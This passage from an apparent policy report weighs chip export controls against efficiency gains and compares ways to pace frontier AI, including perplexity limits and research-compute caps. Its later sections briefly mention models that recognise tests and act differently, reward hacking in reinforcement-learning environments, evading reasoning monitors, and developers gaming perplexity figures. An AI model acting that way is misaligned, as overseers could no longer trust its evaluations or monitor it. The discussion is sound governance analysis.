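One argument is that efficiency gains weaken chip controls every year, because a developer that can reach the same capability with a tenth of the operations needs only a tenth of the chips. The controls may even backfire. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that scarcity can shape training techniques and push Chinese companies toward efficient open-weight models and domestic chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Associated Press that the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. In *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), he acknowledges that Chinese competitors have since become "giants".

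DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash stores 890 bytes of cache in HBM for each token of text it has read, a quarter of V4-Flash's figure and 1/437 of the figure for DeepSeek's first model. A million-token history therefore takes up less than a gigabyte. HBM is what China lacks most, so export controls would be expected to encourage this kind of saving. But HBM is expensive everywhere, and American companies have good reasons to save it too.

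Huang's argument should be treated with more caution. Nvidia has an obvious interest in selling to China, and Beijing was already steering buyers to domestic chips by the time President Trump allowed sales of the H200. Chinese manufacturers have gained market share but can't make enough chips to meet the country's demand.

The opposing argument is that efficiency gains multiply the output of whatever chips a developer has. If both sides adopt a method that is three times as efficient, a sevenfold lead in compute remains sevenfold. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American companies can use them on more chips, while American companies publish much less. If efficiency gains grow with scale as much as they do in some estimates, they would further favor the side with more compute. Lennart Heim, quoted in Hanso (2025), wrote that a "compute advantage compounds into a broader economic advantage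 over time".

The two arguments predict different things about the lag. If efficiency replaces chips, the lag should shrink toward zero however many chips each side has. If efficiency multiplies them, a follower with less compute should stay behind by an interval that depends on the ratio between the two. The earlier formula for how long a threshold lasts gives this interval if the follower's compute also grows fourfold a year (g is again the yearly gain from better algorithms):

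lag = ln(compute ratio) / ln(4 × g)

| Leader's compute relative to follower's | Lag at g = 3 | Lag at g = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 times | 9 months | 6 months |
| 20 times | 14 months | 9 months |

The first row is close to Epoch AI's average of seven months and to the result on private benchmarks. So a follower that has a seventh of the compute and catches up at ordinary rates should be about where Chinese developers are, even without any special talent for efficiency. The match is rough because national compute totals don't reliably indicate how much individual companies use.

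The shrinking lag since V3 is better evidence that efficiency gains can replace chips, especially if American companies' stocks of chips have grown faster than Chinese companies' stocks. However, Epoch AI also finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and its estimate of the average lag for open-weight models has risen from three months to four. The lag seems to have leveled off at a few months.

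The evidence on how much AI service companies can supply favors the view that efficiency gains multiply what chips can do rather than replace the need for them. Fortune (2026) reports that DeepSeek expects to cut V4-Pro's price once Huawei produces more of its new Ascend 950 chips, which suggests that chip supply limits how many customers DeepSeek can serve. American companies have also raised prices and rationed use, but their AI businesses are much larger. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, though some of that difference reflects lower prices and poorer customers.

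The Council on Foreign Relations concludes that the controls should stay. It calculates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would supply more computing power than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. By the estimates above, these exports would also more than double China's entire stock.

On this evidence, efficiency gains have not fully offset the export controls. They have let Chinese companies follow the leaders within months, which is a serious problem for anyone who hoped the controls would keep particular capabilities out of China. But they have not put Chinese companies in the lead, and chips still matter to those companies.

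### Smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation

The comparison so far assumes that the controls worked as written, but they have not prevented smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of all the computing power in the country. Without those chips, the American lead would be about 11 to 1 instead of 7 to 1, and the lag predicted by the formula above would be one to two months longer.

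Epoch AI's figures for China exclude computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, and there is no reliable total for it. The omission is probably large, because the one supplier described earlier, Megaspeed, had chips worth billions of dollars. Chinese developers have therefore had more computing power for training than the domestic stock provides, at least until the rule of November 2026.

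Distillation from American models may also have helped Chinese developers. Tom's Hardware reports that the US government has escalated its accusations of AI theft, but it is unknown how much distillation contributed to any Chinese model's capability. Distillation could explain why Chinese models lag American ones only briefly, but it can't easily explain a Chinese lead, since it requires an existing model to learn from.

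All three make Chinese developers look more efficient than they are, which weakens the claim that efficiency has replaced chips, but they do little to reassure supporters of the controls. If a third of China's computing power arrived illegally, poor enforcement may have undermined the controls as much as good engineering did.

A cleaner test may come in 2027, when DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). Li's source, Eastmoney's *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026), notes that DeepSeek has so far used Ascend chips mainly to run its models. If V5 arrives on time and only a few months behind the frontier, DeepSeek will have done with domestic chips and efficient methods what it did with Nvidia chips for V3. A late or weaker V5 would be harder to interpret, because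 immature software could be the cause as easily as a shortage of chips.

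## Alternatives to counting training operations

As algorithms improve, a fixed number of training operations becomes a less reliable measure of a model's capability. Governments could adjust the number, or measure something else about the model or its developer. An alternative helps only if someone can check the measurement and efficiency gains don't make it obsolete just as quickly. Who pays for the testing and paperwork also matters.

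### Moving the threshold

A law could lower its own threshold every year on a fixed schedule, without waiting for an official or a legislature. The number would have to fall as fast as algorithms improve, and estimates of that speed are too far apart to write into a schedule. Starting from 10^25 operations:

| Assumed yearly gain from algorithms (g) | Threshold after three years | Cost of a run that size |
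|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | about $470,000 |
| 16 | 2.4 × 10^21 | about $3,000 |

At the rental price used throughout this report, a schedule with g = 16 would soon cover student projects. If the law assumed g = 3 but the true rate was 16, a developer could reach the original capability after three years with about 150 times fewer operations than the lowered threshold.

Indexing to effective compute would replace the forecast with a measurement. The law would name a reference method, and each developer would multiply its count of training operations by its efficiency gain over that method.

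That gain is hard to measure because developers would not train a huge model with an outdated method just for comparison. They would compare the two methods in small runs and extrapolate. Suppose a law from 2021 had used OpenAI's 2020 rule for balancing model size and data as its reference, with a threshold of 10^25 operations. By DeepMind's formula, switching to the Chinchilla rule of 2022 cuts the operations needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10^20 operations but about 46 at 10^25. A regulator who relied on the small test would have set the threshold for the new method at 8.3 × 10^24 operations, although a run of 2.2 × 10^23 would already match a 10^25 run under the old rule.

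A more recent reference method would probably reduce the error, but the regulator would have to keep replacing it. Outsiders also can't check the efficiency gain without seeing the developer's algorithms and data, which are among its most valuable secrets. Effective compute seems more useful for deciding when to revise a threshold than as the threshold itself.

### Testing what a model can do

Under a capability trigger, legal duties begin when a model passes a test for a particular ability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes such a test for biological weapons. Novices attempt a simulation of the key steps of an attack, some with access to the model and some without, and the difference in their success rates measures how much the model helps. Some developers' safety frameworks already name dangerous abilities in advance and connect test results to decisions about development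 and release.

Better training methods do not weaken a trigger based on a model's test performance, because the test is the same no matter how few operations training took. Such a trigger also treats a distilled or otherwise shrunken model like the original if it performs as well.

Test results depend on how the tester runs the model. Longer reasoning or repeated attempts may bring out an ability that one try misses, so a failed test shows only that the testers could not get the model to do the task. A general capability index is cheaper than trials with novices but less informative about specific dangers. Epoch AI notes that the faster progress on its measures is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers.

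A government can test a domestic company's model if the law gives it access. Testing a rival country's model is harder. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, name three difficulties: confirming that the right model is being tested, protecting both sides' secrets, and having tests that work. Trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that run only code both sides have approved, could help with the first two, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state. Better chips would also not solve the problem of models that recognize a test and behave differently.

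Good safety tests are expensive, which is the main argument for keeping a compute threshold as a first filter. Also, by the time a model fails a test, the developer has already trained it and someone could steal it.

### Regulating the company

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the policy analyst Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the largest AI developers as companies rather than regulating their individual models. Annual spending on AI research and development could determine which companies the law covers. This approach is closer to how governments supervise banks, and it suits risks that don't come from any single released model, such as weak security or careless use of unreleased models inside the company.

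If a rule covered companies that spend more than $1 billion a year, a company that spends $5 billion would be covered whether its best model took 10^26 operations to train or 10^25. Better algorithms let the company do more with the money, but it has no reason to cut its spending while its competitors maintain theirs.

Accountants already audit research spending, so regulators could check it more easily than a capability or an efficiency gain. But a company like Amazon would have to separate its AI research spending from its other spending, and the law would need rules about affiliates and contractors.

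Efficiency gains erode the rule's coverage of smaller developers. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million. Even if the research behind it had cost fifty times as much, the total would have been about $286 million, well below the rule's spending threshold. A spending test therefore continues to cover the leading developers and exempts start-ups, but it does little about a dangerous capability once it becomes cheap to develop.

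### A limit on log-perplexity

Log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, measures the result of pretraining instead of the computation used. In a post on 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki published OpenAI's figures and proposed using the measure to slow development. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces the key passage. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. Under his proposal, developers would agree on a series of "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross the first until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. The agreement would have to define "well enough" concretely, for example by requiring a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

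OpenAI is already close to that range. The Chinese news article *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that its unreleased November model scores 0.732. At the pace Cotra and Denain measured since February 2026, a fall of 0.156 a year, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the earlier pace of 0.022 a year, it would take between one and a half and two and a half years.

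A perplexity limit holds up well against the efficiency gains that undermine compute thresholds. If the limit is 0.70, a developer that finds a way to reach it with half the operations still has to stop there. Perplexity also remains useful as models improve, unlike most benchmarks, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning starts.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the post the most important thing the company had published in a while and hoped the field would agree on common limits. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for such limits. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes both and describes the measure as useful but incomplete. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) examine a simple version in which companies train no model with a lower perplexity for at least the next few months.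 They would welcome it but prefer other ways of slowing down.

They also point out that Pachocki does not say in the post who would judge compliance. In an earlier essay, *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) suggested that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce safety standards for continued development.

### Comparing one company with another

Companies split text into tokens differently, which changes the average error per token. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-character passage equally well:

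| | Tokens | Total error | Error per token | Error per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 250 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Model B | 320 | 200 | 0.625 | 0.20 |

A limit of 0.70 per token would forbid model B and allow model A. Davidmanheim objects to per-token limits because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to the limit. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this is not hard, and the last column shows how.

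Anthropic and OpenAI also use different test texts. Anthropic's latest internal model has a loss of 0.225, less than a third of OpenAI's figure, but that doesn't make it three times better. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily make a shared test set. It would have to stay secret or be replaced often, because a model trained on the text would score too well.

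### What a perplexity limit leaves out

The more serious objection is that the limit ignores everything after pretraining. 机器之心 reports the figures Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, used to make this point. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index, the ECI.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
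| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Similarly, the score rose from 130 to 140.5 between Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the loss stayed at 0.279.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress such a limit would leave untouched. The study covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the log-perplexity of each base model on text newer than its training data, corrected for the tokenizer, and fitted a straight-line formula:

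capability score = constant + a × log-perplexity + b × release date

The coefficient b, the yearly improvement among models whose base models predict text equally well, was 6.9 ECI points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so scores at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

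Ivanov says it is far from certain that the result carries over. Companies at a limit would move staff and chips into reinforcement learning, which could make the remaining progress faster than 52%. But some of open-weight developers' gains at fixed perplexity may come from learning from stronger closed models, and the leading company has no stronger model to learn from. The test does weaken one earlier doubt about OpenAI's chart, that it used only code, because Ivanov got nearly the same result with code, web text and a mixture of other data.

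### Gaming the number

A developer can make a model's log-perplexity worse without making the model much less useful. Ivanov gives the example, also used by Larsen and colleagues, of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its log-perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, yet it could be extremely capable. A less obvious trick would be to reduce the probability that the model gives each correct token by 5%. That adds 0.05 to the log-perplexity, so a model at 0.68 would appear to be at 0.73 while giving almost the same answers.

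Auditors could catch crude tricks by reading the training code, or by briefly training the model further to see whether the missing ability returns. Other cases would be harder to judge. According to 机器之心, Kaplan mentions changes to the learning rate at the end of training, additional training objectives, and models that do not work by predicting the next token. Each can raise the measured loss, but a developer may have legitimate reasons for using it.

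Kaplan adds that customers do not pay for low loss, so a worse figure does not hurt a company's sales, whereas a company that wants a lower score on a capability index has to sell a worse product or lie. This argument is good for products on the market but weaker for unreleased models, which have no customers.

Under a perplexity limit, researchers would also keep finding better training methods that their company could not yet fully apply. Larsen and colleagues warn that someone could steal this backlog of methods, or that a company could catch up very quickly once it was free of the limit. They would like the agreement to restrict research on pretraining algorithms too, but they note that nearly every way of slowing AI development creates some backlog and that the delay can still be worthwhile.

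### Anthropic's proposed measures

Kaplan shares Pachocki's aim of preventing AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, and considers loss an excellent research tool. Kaplan's worry that a pretraining limit would push companies toward reinforcement learning is based partly on Anthropic's experience. The company runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a flaw in one environment's rewards can teach a model to seek high scores by bad means.

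There is little evidence that smaller base models with more reinforcement learning would be more dangerous. Kaplan gives misbehavior scores (lower is better) from automated audits of four recent Claude models. They fall from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 was the most aware of being tested, so it may have behaved better just for the audit. Larger base models can also do more without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan acknowledges that risk and expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they monitor.

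Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning and add three other things to track, according to 机器之心:

- the capability of finished models, on an index such as the ECI
- their ability to evade monitoring
- how much AI speeds up AI research, and how far people stay involved in it

Together these would reflect progress from reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. They are harder to turn into a single limit, and their results can also be hard to compare. In Kaplan's charts, for example, Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public configurations.

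Someone inside the company also needs to check the measures, because the models that matter most for research may not be public. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for legislation: embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, speed limits on AI self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. One suggested speed limit would make a company wait some days before using a new internal model for research on more capable AI. This arrangement would burden hardly anyone beyond a handful of leading companies, but it would not cover a follower that reproduces their models more cheaply.

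### Limiting research compute

Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any training run, even with no limit on the pace of its research. Compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI development, though, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies disclose how they divide all their computing and cut the share used to make AI more capable.

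Each company would log every job run on its chips, including the chip-hours used, who started it, and the model or data involved. It would convert usage on different chips into a common unit, such as H100 equivalents, and sort the jobs using AI and human judgment. Any work that makes models more capable would count as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. This would include experiments on algorithms and data, training runs, and work on either by the company's own AI agents. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not classed as capabilities research. An outside auditor would check the report.

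In one example, a company without a limit uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 2% for customer use that feeds back into training, for a total capabilities share of 66%. Serving other customers takes 19%, and the rest goes to misuse monitoring, other research and idle chips. Under the limit, the capabilities share falls to 20%, and serving customers rises to 51%. The company would give up some research speed but could sell far more of its compute, so this might be one of the cheaper ways to slow down.

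Cutting research's share of a company's compute from 66% to 20% reduces research compute by a factor of 3.3. If the company's total compute grew fourfold a year, as compute for the largest training runs has historically, research compute would return to its old level in about ten months. To keep it down, the permitted share would have to keep falling, or the limit would have to be a fixed amount of computing.

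Better algorithms also make each remaining chip-hour more productive. But researchers need compute to find better algorithms, so the limit, unlike a training-compute threshold, slows some of the algorithmic progress that erodes it. It would probably slow research by less than the full factor of 3.3, since Anthropic's recent acceleration came without faster growth in training compute.

Verification takes far more work than it does for a training threshold, because the auditor has to judge what each job was for. Dean and Larsen consider the basic design too weak to verify a slowdown, but estimate that additional auditing could keep the error to about 6%. They suggest that companies report the figures first in the safety plans California requires, and later in financial reports, where false statements carry real liability. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development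 inside frontier labs* gives a first snapshot of how the company allocates its compute.

Rival governments would need stronger proof. Scher and Thiergart describe a form of compute accounting in which a data center declares all its jobs and inspectors rerun some of them in a facility that both sides trust. This is meant to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. Another option is to slow the outside connections of each group of, say, 128 chips so that the group can serve text to users but can't efficiently join a large training run. Most of the methods Scher and Thiergart examined in 2024 still needed years of development.

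### The measures compared

The table shows whether each measure reflects an efficiency gain. Research spending never does, so efficient small developers can stay outside the rules, though large companies remain covered.

| Measure | More operations per chip | Better memory and links | Better pretraining methods and data | Reinforcement learning | Longer reasoning in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
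| Fixed training-compute threshold | if the run grows | if the run grows | no | its operations, not its full effect | no |
| Threshold indexed to effective compute | if the run grows | if the run grows | yes, if the reference comparison is right | depends on the performance measure | no |
| Capability tests | yes | yes | yes | yes | only if testers allow for it |
| Company's research spending | no | no | no | no | no |
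| Log-perplexity limit | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Limit on the share of research compute | no, because total compute can grow | no | no, but it slows the search for them | its compute, not its full effect | only in the company's own research |
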